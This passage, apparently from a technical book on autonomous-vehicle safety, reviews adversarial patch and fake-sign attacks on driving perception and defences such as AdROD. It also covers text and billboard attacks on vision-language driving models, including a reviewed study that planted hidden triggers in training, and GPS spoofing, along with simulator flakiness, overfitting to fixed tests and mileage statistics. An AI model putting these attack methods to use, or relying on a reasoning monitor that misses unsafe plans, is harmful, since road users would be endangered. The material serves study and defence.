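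Memory cannot be the whole explanation either. Car 1 had no memory, yet all six attacks on it failed. Car 2 remembered stop signs for at least a minute, yet it was the only car on which an attack succeeded. Two cars are too few to establish a pattern, but something else in their software evidently matters more than memory for stop signs.

A later experiment gives some support to the prediction about faking. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to a person but that a car's recognition system classifies as a road sign. The attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time on commercial systems from two leading brands, with two types of sign. This is far above 6.67 per cent, but memory explains at most part of the difference,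 because the attack was newer and, in tests on research models, was also far more effective than older faking attacks.

An attacker also doesn't need access to a real sign, because a fake one could go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. In simulation, Ma and colleagues' attack caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while the older attacks they used for comparison never did. Fake signs are therefore an easy way to provoke the needless stops that fall-back designers worry about.

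### What defences cost in driving perception

Adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers, has a similar drawback in driving. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on one camera-based detector, using printed-style patterns digitally added to pictures of stop signs, people and cars. It measured ordinary performance by mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over many thresholds and types of object and is 1 for a perfect detector.

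| Defence | Score on clean images | Attacks that succeed: stop signs | People | Cars | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.562 | 73% | 69% | 91% | 1.0 |
| Smoothing sharp detail | 0.472 | 52% | 56% | 65% | 1.1 |
| Image compression | 0.537 | 75% | 67% | 90% | 6.7 |
| Repeated masking of image regions | 0.557 | 65% | 52% | 91% | 96.6 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 0.539 | 19% | 68% | 61% | 1.0 |
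| AdROD, always on | 0.541 | 20% | 17% | 25% | 13.1 |

Adversarial training adds no delay on the road, since all the extra work happens beforehand. But this detector was trained on altered stop signs, and the training barely protected its detection of people. A manufacturer that reported only the stop-sign result would make the detector seem much more resilient than it is.

Both defended detectors also raised more false alarms. For every 100 correct detections on ordinary photographs, the undefended detector made 50 false ones, the adversarially trained detector 58 and AdROD 55. The photographs came from a general collection, not from a car, so the comparison between detectors is more informative than the individual figures.

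AdROD, Wu and colleagues' defence, uses random numbers to make ten slightly different detectors for every frame and gives each one its own scrambled version of the picture. An attacker who learns how AdROD works still can't predict which ten detectors the car will use, and a pattern that fools one detector often fails on another.

Keeping every object that any of the ten detectors finds would make the system very hard to fool, but it would also keep every false alarm. That rule lowered the score on clean images to 0.424. Wu and colleagues recovered most of the loss by using disagreement among the detectors. When someone attacks a real object, some detectors still detect it strongly and others don't, whereas they tend to agree about an ordinary false alarm. AdROD therefore keeps a weak detection only if the detectors disagree about it.

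AdROD slowed detection from 66.9 frames a second to 5.4 on a small computer of the kind used in robots. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2.6 metres between results with AdROD, compared with about 0.2 metres without it.

A second version of AdROD runs the ten detectors only after an object that the car was tracking suddenly vanishes. In normal driving it takes 3 per cent more time than the undefended detector, and under attack it processes 13.9 frames a second. In an outdoor test, the attack succeeded in 3.3 per cent of frames if the defence started after one missed frame, 5.8 per cent after three and 7.9 per cent after five. Wu and colleagues chose three because a one-frame rule set off the defence at almost every momentary miss.

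Bad weather would probably make such attack detectors less useful. Spray from a lorry can make a sign vanish as abruptly as a sticker does, and each event would use up computing time when the car needs it most. A check that compares camera and lidar has a similar problem. If haze cuts the lidar's range to 10 metres while the camera can still detect a car at 50, the two sensors will disagree about everything in between. The designer could make the check more tolerant in haze, but an attacker could then evade it by waiting for haze.

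The second version is also harder to test because it needs continuous video. Both versions use random numbers, as randomized smoothing does, which makes failures harder to reproduce.

The defence also performed worse on data that someone else had collected. In the team's own outdoor test, the attack succeeded in 2.5 per cent of frames against the always-on version. On recordings from a vehicle security contest, made with a wider camera at 20 km/h, it succeeded in 22 to 31 per cent. The undefended detector failed in more than 70 per cent of those frames, so the defence still helped a lot, but much less than one would expect from the first test.

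Localization shows the same trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resilience to attack. Some vehicles locate themselves by matching a camera image to stored pictures of known places. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) compares plain adversarial training with a gentler method on two such systems, neither of which had any resistance to attack at first. The gentler method lost 4.6 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on one system and 4.7 on the other, and reached 47.3 and 55.3 per cent accuracy under attack. Plain training eventually reached 56.1 and 58.3 per cent under attack, but it had already lost 13 to 14 points of ordinary accuracy by the time it overtook the gentler method.

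These comparisons are possible because both papers include the undefended system. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), research on robust image classifiers usually leaves it out and reports only the defended network's accuracy on clean and attacked images. A reader who sees 84 per cent clean accuracy cannot tell whether the defence lowered it by two points or ten. Anyone buying a perception system should ask for the undefended system's accuracy as well.

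### Models that drive from images and language

Some newer end-to-end driving systems take in text as well as camera images. A vision-language model describes the scene and recommends an action in words. A vision-language-action model also produces the path the vehicle should follow.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, attacked three vision-language models in the CARLA simulator. They put a misleading pattern on an advertising panel at a bus shelter, where the safe action was to stop for a pedestrian. They put another on a motorway billboard, where turning right meant hitting a concrete barrier. The attackers could send images to a model and read its answers but had no access to its internal workings.

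The three models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5 to 76.0 per cent of frames with the patterns and in 3.8 to 6.3 per cent without them, which is already an alarming rate for a car. The errors lasted six to eight consecutive frames on average. Frames were sampled half a second apart, so the errors lasted three to four seconds, and a rule that waits for several matching answers would not have filtered them out. The experiment covered only two scenes and measured recommendations, not collisions.

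Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, corrupted the text but not the images in tests of two versions of Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that writes out its reasoning before it produces a path. They changed capital letters, scrambled words and added typing errors, much as a poor speech-recognition system might. In a simulator where each decision affected the next scene, these changes pushed the vehicle off its normal path by more than a set amount in 72 per cent of runs with the first version and 48 per cent with the second.

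In that test, the program picked an error at random for each decision rather than searching for the most harmful one, so the result is evidence about reliability as much as about resilience to attack. Correctly spelled malicious instructions had little effect, which suggests that the models had learned to handle malicious instructions better than typing errors.

Changes in the written reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the path. Sometimes the text changed a lot while the path hardly changed, and sometimes the reverse happened. A person or monitor checking only the reasoning for safety could therefore approve a path that leads off the road.

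The second version, which had received extra training by trial and error, was harder to disturb. When an attack on its reasoning did succeed, however, the risk of collision tended to rise, which did not happen consistently with the first version. A simple program that corrected spelling and removed odd characters cut the success rate of attacks on the first version's reasoning from 84 to 43 per cent with almost no delay, though it would do nothing against a misleading billboard.

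Teymoorianfard and colleagues review attacks on similar models that control robot arms. Researchers have misled the models with visual patterns, interfered with the robots' sensors, planted hidden triggers during training and made the models stop issuing movement commands. Most of these studies measure whether the robot fails its task. Freezing may be harmless for an arm on a workbench, but a walking robot that freezes may fall.

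### False positions

Drones usually depend more on satellite positioning than cars do, because they often have no detailed map to match against their surroundings. A jammer drowns out the weak satellite signals, leaving the receiver without a position, while a spoofer broadcasts imitation signals that make the receiver calculate a wrong position. Jamming is easier to do and to notice than spoofing.

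In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed a small helicopter drone at White Sands in New Mexico. The autopilot and its controls worked correctly throughout, but the false signals indicated that the hovering drone was rising. The autopilot therefore flew it downwards, and a safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground.

A drone can compare the satellite position with its own measurements of acceleration, which a radio signal cannot alter. The difficulty is that small measurement errors grow. A constant error b in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of

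½ × b × t²

after t seconds. With an error of 0.05 m/s², that is 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. The check therefore has to tolerate a growing disagreement, and a spoofer who moves the false position slowly can stay within it. Most navigation software also keeps correcting its own estimate from the satellite readings, so a slow enough shift drags the estimate along with it.

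A stricter check catches smaller shifts but reacts more often to harmless errors, such as those caused by signals bouncing off buildings. Any jammer can bring down a drone that lands whenever the two positions disagree, possibly onto a road. If the fall-back is to fly home instead, the drone needs the position it has just rejected. Cameras that track the ground can help it navigate by day, but they work less well over water or in fog.

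### From a fooled model to a crash

Curran and colleagues complain that research teams define a successful attack differently. Some count a wrong label, others count getting past a popular defence, and few check whether the vehicle would do anything dangerous. In a test on recorded scenes, Teymoorianfard and colleagues searched for text errors that made the first Alpamayo model's predicted path clearly worse. Among the successful attacks, the path led to a collision in only 15.6 per cent of cases, compared with about 9.8 per cent for the same scenes with clean text.

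Wu and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stop sign with a misleading pattern on it. The car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames, two of them consecutive. Without the pattern, it stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the pattern, the undefended car did worse as speed rose, and at 40 km/h it missed more than half its stops even when the team had weakened the pattern somewhat.

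Both versions of AdROD stopped the car every time at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the always-on version still never missed a stop, but the on-demand version occasionally did because the car had too few frames to track the sign before it vanished. When the team cut the perception rate to 5–10 frames a second, the on-demand version missed more stops at that speed, while the always-on version still missed none. Judged by success rate per frame, the two versions would have seemed only slightly different.

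The outdoor tests used the same kind of pattern, which had no effect until the car was within 12 metres of the sign. A car with the memory that Wang and colleagues found would probably have detected the sign by then and remembered it. A map that includes the sign or an attentive driver would also help. Attack experiments on a single detector leave out the memory, the map and the driver.

The same experiments can also make a system look safer than it is. Like measurements of robust accuracy, they cover only known attacks, so the highest success rate measured is a lower bound on the system's vulnerability. To get a closer estimate, Wu and colleagues attacked their own defence knowing everything about its design except the random numbers. The best of these attacks on stop signs succeeded in 25.7 per cent of cases, compared with 19.5 per cent for an attacker who knew only the undefended detector.

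## Simulation, repeated tests and reproducibility

Engineers usually test a defence or a fall-back in a simulator first, because they can stage the same near-collision hundreds of times without hurting anyone. People mean different things when they say that repeated tests give "the same result". A programmer may want the software to issue exactly the same steering and braking commands whenever it receives the same inputs. A tester may only need each repeat to give the same pass-or-fail verdict. A regulator may want a second laboratory, with its own computers or track, to reach the same finding.

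Repeated runs of a test can give the same verdict without being identical. For example, a car might stop 2.0 metres from a pedestrian in one run and 2.1 metres away in the next, and both runs would count as "no collision". Software engineers call a test flaky if its verdict changes from run to run although nobody has changed the software or the test.

### Where the differences come from

Computers round most numbers after every calculation, so the order of the calculations can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts, works on them at the same time and may combine them in a different order on each run. If the order stays the same, however, the same program on the same hardware makes the same rounding errors, as Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021)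 point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*.

Timing is another source of variation between runs. The camera, the planner and the surrounding traffic may each run in a separate thread, a sequence of instructions that the computer carries out alongside others. If the planner starts a thousandth of a second before a new image arrives, it uses the old one. Many simulators therefore offer a stepped mode that runs tasks in turn. But Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin warn in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* that variation returns if programmers implement this mode badly or schedule tasks by the real clock instead of the simulated one.

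Some driving simulators run on video game engines, which prioritize smooth graphics over exact repeatability. CARLA, for example, uses Unreal Engine. In many games, the length of each physics step depends on how long the previous frame took to draw, so objects can end up in slightly different positions when a scenario is repeated. A tester may notice such a difference in a car's position, even if a player would not notice it in a game.

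Other variation is deliberate. A simulated lidar may drop weak reflections at random because real lidars do, and nobody can switch this noise off on a real car. The driving software can be random too. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes one system with a randomized optimizer and another whose learned model generates the robot's movements partly at random.

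### How one frame changes a verdict

Suppose a simulator updates its world 20 times a second, so each frame lasts 0.05 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs 13.8 metres to stop. In the first run, the planner receives an image of a pedestrian 14 metres ahead. The car brakes at once and stops about 20 centimetres short of the pedestrian.

In the second run, the planner starts just before the image arrives and has to wait for the next frame. The car covers another 0.7 metres in that time. It has only 13.3 metres to stop, and it hits the pedestrian at 9 km/h.

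If the pedestrian had been 20 metres away, the lost frame wouldn't have changed the verdict. Flaky verdicts are therefore most likely in close calls, which are also the cases testers search for.

### How often simulated tests disagree with themselves

Chance and colleagues scripted six scenes at a T-junction in CARLA. The cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes, with no self-driving software involved. The team ran each scene 1,000 times while other programs took up as much as 95 per cent of the computer's capacity. They then calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position at each moment. The largest values were:

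| Road users | Without a collision | With a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 3 cm | 31 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian | 7 cm | 59 cm |
| Two pedestrians | Less than a billionth of a millimetre | Less than a billionth of a millimetre |

All the values fell below 1 centimetre when Chance and colleagues kept the load to 75 per cent or less and excluded everything after a collision. In one scene, a car that was not involved in a collision began to stray from its usual path about five seconds after it. They recommend stopping a simulated test at the first impact.

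Variation can also be rare enough to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three differed by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, a tester who made only 100 runs would have had a 74 per cent chance of seeing none of these deviations.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, added driving software and checked whether test verdicts changed between runs. They generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driving program and ran each test ten times. Four of the combinations were tested against four requirements: stay in lane, keep clear of other vehicles, keep clear of fixed objects, and arrive on time. The table gives the share of tests whose verdict changed, for whichever requirement had the highest share.

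| Simulator and driving program | Tests | Flaky tests, worst requirement |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG with its built-in driver | 1,000 | 74% |
| CARLA with Transfuser, an end-to-end system | 100 | 40% |
| CARLA with its built-in controller | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA with Pylot, a modular system | 1,000 | 6% |
| BeamNG with its built-in driver, lane-keeping only on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |

The rates for CARLA range from 6 to 40 per cent, so flakiness depends on the driving program as well as the simulator. If a program often comes close to breaking a rule, a small disturbance can reverse more of its test verdicts.

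One response is to discard flaky tests. The 2022 paper *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* reports that 1 to 5 per cent of tests were flaky and excludes them from its dataset. Amini and colleagues advise against this. They watched videos of 40 tests with varying results and found only one with a physically impossible run, in which the streets disappeared. In 11, the vehicles became unstable. The other 28 showed ordinary variations, such as a car that narrowly missed a bicycle in one run and hit it in another. A real car might do either, so discarding the test would remove evidence of a possible collision.

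Repeating tests also uncovered more failures. With Pylot, the car came too close to another vehicle in 19 tests when each test was run once, and in 66 when each was run ten times.

Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each and found that 31.3 per cent were flaky. In one flaky scenario, the test car met a red car at a four-way junction. The test car passed safely in some runs and collided in others. In a third outcome neither car moved, and in a fourth the test car eventually tried to force its way through and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

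In a later experiment with newer software and 220 other scenarios, the same team found that 43.6 per cent were flaky. Osikowicz and colleagues counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations changed, even if the car failed every time, so their rates aren't directly comparable with Amini's. They also compared the sensor data and commands from repeated runs, which diverged in all 220 scenarios. In 217 of them, the divergence appeared within the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests that it usually starts when CARLA sets up the scene. However, 124 scenarios produced the same violations in all ten runs.

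In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. This shows that simulated tests can be highly repeatable, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two simulators because the MetaDrive tests used a different driving program and had no pedestrians or cyclists.

Repeating simulated tests can take a long time. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) averaged about 13 minutes each. At that rate, one computer would need 90 days to run 1,000 scenarios ten times each. Running several copies of the simulator at once would be faster, but it could load the computer heavily, and Chance and colleagues found the most variation under heavy load. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run which tests would vary, so that testers could repeat only those. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine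 precision and recall, were between 82 and 96 per cent.

### When another laboratory repeats the test

A result that is stable on one computer may not be stable on another. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) used different hardware to rerun 137 tests of ordinary software that an earlier large-scale study had labelled flaky. Only 62 gave changing verdicts, while 61 passed every time in up to 100 runs. The programs were unrelated to driving, but a driving laboratory could be misled in the same way, because processor load and timing also affect simulators.

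A second laboratory may also use a different simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes running tests in two simulators and giving more weight to verdicts on which they agree. This helps to catch a fault in one simulator, but it doesn't help if both leave out the same thing, such as dirt on the camera lens.

### Simulated and real results

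The reality gap is the difference between a simulated test and the corresponding real one. It is distinct from flakiness, since a simulator could give the same result every time and still be wrong. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways the gap does harm. A simulator can miss failures that would happen on the road, which gives false confidence. It can also raise false alarms, so that engineers spend time fixing faults the real car doesn't have.

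Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both errors in an experiment with a small model car on indoor tracks. They tested an end-to-end program that steered by camera and a modular one that detected obstacles by lidar. Besides pure simulation and real driving, they used two mixed methods. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car moved around the room but its driving program received simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the program received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The number of failed runs was:

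| Method | Camera program, difficult course | Lidar program, difficult course | Camera program, unfamiliar room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 | Not tested |
| Mixed reality | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Real driving | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 |

Simulation understated the camera program's performance on the difficult course and overstated performance in the other two cases. To find out why simulation had missed the lidar program's failures, the team gave that program the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so the failures had come from perception. The simulated car's left-turn circle was also about 45 per cent tighter than the real car's, but differences in movement mattered less overall than differences in sensor data.

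Mixed reality matched real driving exactly, but this is partly luck, because a method with a true failure rate of one half gives exactly four failures in eight runs only 27 per cent of the time. The model car was also driven indoors, without rain, glare or fast traffic, so the experiment shows that the gap can reverse a test result, but not how often it does for full-size cars.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) combined simulation with track tests of a full-size car. The team chose two tests that the car had failed in simulation and ran them eight times in total on a track. Five runs were unsafe, so the simulation had pointed to real faults. In one of them, the car braked for a hesitating pedestrian target, repeatedly inched forward and finally hit it. Simulation was less good at predicting distances. In a test that had looked safe in simulation, with a gap of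 5.85 metres, the real car came within 1.94 metres. Track results weren't very repeatable, and in another test the smallest gap ranged from 3 to 14 metres between runs.

Drones have similar problems. *SensoDat* (2024) notes that their behaviour differs between simulated runs and also between simulation and the real world.

How much realism a simulator needs depends on what is being tested. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control might be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. Shadows, reflections and the way materials deform are especially hard to reproduce. Even when simulated images are more realistic, the car may respond to them differently than it would to real scenes. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed in 2026, only 61 used measures from more than one of four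 groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes.

The main test methods compare as follows:

| Method | Repeatability | Realism | Rare events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nearly perfect in some set-ups, poor in others | Often adequate for planning, weaker for sensors and hardware timing | Testers can create any event they think of and can model |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A real vehicle adds small variations | Real steering and brakes, with partly or wholly simulated surroundings | Testers can stage dangerous events with virtual road users |
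| Test track | Weather, tyres and the timing of dummies vary | Real vehicle and sensors, but staged traffic | Testers can stage a small number safely |
| Open road | No encounter happens twice | Real traffic, weather and people | Testers have to wait for them |

No method in the table is best on every measure, so developers use the methods in sequence. They can search thousands of simulated scenes for failures, repeat the worst on a track, and then drive on roads to find events that nobody thought of. Estimating a failure rate from those road miles is a separate statistical problem.

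### Tuning to the test

A test that never changes is easy to repeat, but developers can also prepare for it, even without cheating. Suppose a company has 20 versions of its software, each of which would fail 10 per cent of all possible scenarios, and tests them on the same 100 scenarios. If their failures are independent, the best version will typically fail about five. The company releases that version and reports a 5 per cent failure rate, but the software still fails about 10 per cent of new scenarios.

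Repairs can have the same effect. If a car always meets the test dummy at 40 km/h, developers may adjust the software until it brakes perfectly at 40 without finding out what happens at 43. A tester can prevent this by drawing the speed, lighting and the dummy's starting point at random from a stated range, so that developers have to make the car work across the whole range.

Choosing tests at random makes results harder to compare. If each of two identical cars has a 90 per cent chance of passing an approach, and each makes 20 randomly chosen approaches, one could easily pass 17 and the other all 20. A buyer might wrongly conclude that the second car was safer.

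A reasonable compromise is to draw the test conditions after the developers have submitted their software, use the same draw for every car, and publish it afterwards so that other laboratories can repeat the test. Developers can then prepare for the published conditions, so the next round needs a new draw.

### Rehearsed attacks and random defences

Attackers can also exploit repeatable behaviour. Someone who buys a car of the same model can test stickers on a private road until one fools the detector. If the software always responds to a given scene in the same way, that sticker is likely to work on a public road as well. If each of 100 patterns has an independent 1 per cent chance of fooling a fixed detector, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent, and the attacker will know which patterns work.

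Random defences make rehearsing an attack less useful. AdROD draws new random numbers for every frame, and randomized smoothing also uses random noise. An attacker might find a pattern that fools such a system on one approach in five, but could not tell in advance whether it would work on the next car. This uncertainty is a serious obstacle for an attacker with a single target, but much less of one for an attacker who only wants to cause accidents, because the same pattern would still fool about 200 of the next 1,000 cars.

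The randomness also makes testing harder. An engineer who replays the attack will see the car behave correctly four times out of five. If the engineer then installs a patch and the car passes three runs in a row, the patch may have done nothing, because the car would pass three in a row 51 per cent of the time without it.

### Recorded seeds and pass rates

Defenders of random methods reply that the randomness can be replayed. Programs usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If a car records its seeds, sensor data and software version, investigators can later rerun the software with the same data and random numbers. An attacker cannot predict the numbers in advance if the seeds are secret and hard to guess, so the time of day would be a poor seed.

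Fixing the random seed works well for deliberate randomness, but it doesn't control which thread finishes first or the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers. A fixed seed is also less useful after a software update. If the new version draws one extra random number early in the run, every later part of the program receives different numbers, and engineers can't tell whether a change in behaviour came from the update or from the new numbers.

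Researchers can try to reproduce a test's pass rate instead of an individual run. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) advises them to assume that all tests are flaky and to treat the outcomes statistically. If one laboratory records 90 passes in 100 runs and another records 84, chance could easily produce that difference, so the second result is consistent with the first.

A pass rate from only a few runs is weak evidence. Ten passes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a failure, which is 65 hours for a single scenario at 13 minutes per run.

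Even this assumes that the runs are independent. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) ran each test 10,000 times per software release. It warns that runs on a shared computing cluster may not be independent, because other jobs and changing processor speeds can affect many of them together. The usual margin of error is then too narrow. A driving laboratory that made all 300 runs overnight on a lightly loaded computer could get a different pass rate on a busy afternoon.

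Neither seeds nor pass rates can correct a test that is consistently wrong. The model car's camera program failed all five simulated runs of a course that it completed in all five real runs. Another hundred simulated runs would probably have made the false alarm look more certain. A false pass is more dangerous, because the same car could pass 300 runs in a row in a simulator that leaves out glare without ever being tested in low sun.

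A real fault can also be perfectly reproducible. If every car in a fleet misjudges the same junction in the same way, engineers will find the cause more easily than if the error appeared once in 1,000 runs. But every car that uses the junction is at risk until they fix the fault.

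## What driving records can show about reliability

Records of real driving include the rain, glare and odd behaviour that a simulator may leave out. Dividing the number of crashes by the distance driven gives a failure rate, but the worst failures are so rare that even a long record may contain none. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A car with three times that death rate would still have about an even chance of covering 20 million miles without killing anyone.

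### Miles without a death

How many miles would be enough? Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), answered this for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Suppose a car has the same small probability λ of a fatal failure in every mile, and one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance that it covers n miles without a failure is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−λn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a clean run so long that a car with rate λ would manage it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C gives

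n = −ln(1 − C)/λ

For 95 per cent confidence, the car has to drive about three times the average distance between failures without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles (443 million km). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Each death during the test increases the distance required. With one death, the test must be long enough that a car with rate λ would have had at most one death only 5 per cent of the time. That distance n satisfies e^(−λn) × (1 + λn) = 0.05, which gives 435 million miles. With two deaths, the distance is 578 million miles.

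Showing that a car is no worse than a human driver is also easier than measuring its rate or showing that it is slightly better. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Injuries (77) | Crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
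| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% better than humans is better, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row depends on the size of the improvement. If the car were only 5 per cent better, proving that its death rate was lower would take 215 billion miles. If its death rate were 80 per cent lower, 578 million miles with no more than two deaths would be enough, and the car would have an 87 per cent chance of passing that test.

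When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, added about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026. A large fleet already in service can therefore drive the distances in the first row. But developers still cannot demonstrate a low death rate by test driving before they put the cars on sale, which was Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion.

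### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced the same problem earlier. They usually aim for less than one catastrophic failure of an airliner's critical systems in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Human driving results in about one death per 3.7 million hours, at an average of 25 mph, so the aviation target is roughly 270 times stricter.

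In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing could not establish such a rate for software. Running several differently written programs side by side did not solve the problem, because multiplying their failure rates is valid only if they fail independently. Showing that they do would take as much testing as establishing the rate directly.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a different argument. If an assessor starts with no reason to prefer one failure rate to another, and a system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another thousand.

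Zhao, Salako and colleagues, including Strigini, continued this work for driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). They accept that operational testing alone cannot support convincing arguments for "ultra-high reliability". They ask how far other evidence can make up the shortfall.

### Starting from what engineers already know

Before a car reaches public roads, its engineers have usually verified some parts, run simulations and watched how similar designs performed. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge in an estimate of the car's failure rate. An assessor first assigns a degree of belief to every possible rate (the prior), then shifts belief towards the rates that best explain the test results (the posterior). But nobody has grounds for such a detailed prior, and when a test has produced few failures or none, the made-up details can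 determine the estimate.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor supplies three numbers:

- ε, the failure rate that the developers aimed for
- θ, the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the car meets that goal
- a lower limit on the failure rate, since tyres burst even on a car with perfect software

Infinitely many priors fit these numbers. The method uses the one that gives the claim the least support, so the result does not depend on optimistic assumptions the assessor cannot justify.

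Suppose the claim is that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate p, and that the test produces no deaths. The worst prior then has only two points. It puts belief θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p. Doubt about a much higher rate would do the claim less harm, because a few million clean miles would nearly rule that rate out. Doubt below p would actually support the claim. The assessor's confidence after n clean miles is therefore at least

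θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

In one example, the developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that they succeeded, which is odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. A car that meets the goal has a 99 per cent chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, compared with 47 per cent for a car slightly worse than a human driver. Driving that far without a death therefore roughly doubles the odds, which is enough to reach 95 per cent confidence.

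With only 10 per cent initial confidence, the same claim takes 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock's figure. Applying the formulas to a test with one death gives the second row:

| Deaths in the test | Classical calculation | Conservative Bayesian, 90% initial confidence | Conservative Bayesian, 10% initial confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 275 million miles | 69 million | 476 million |
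| One | 435 million | 1.56 billion | 1.96 billion |

One death removes most of the advantage of a strong initial belief. Under the three numbers, a car that meets the goal could be almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death in such a car would be practically impossible, so the worst-case interpretation of a death is that the car doesn't meet the goal.

The low figure of 69 million miles also depends on having good grounds for 90 per cent confidence in such an ambitious goal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple, verified safety system could provide some of those grounds, but acknowledge that more research is needed to support such strong beliefs. The verified braking layer of Perception Simplex, for instance, covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, which excludes most of the ways a car can kill a pedestrian.

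### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a web page that it updates regularly, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The page compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers:

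| Severity | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals in the table allow for chance in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human rates as exact. The intervals Waymo plots also allow for chance in the human rates, but that adds little uncertainty because people drive billions of miles in these cities. The interval for serious crashes is wide because Waymo had only about three of them, compared with the about 58 that human drivers would have had.

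Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference. Its mileage is close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation applies only to a record without deaths and uses a national death rate that includes motorways and motorcycles.

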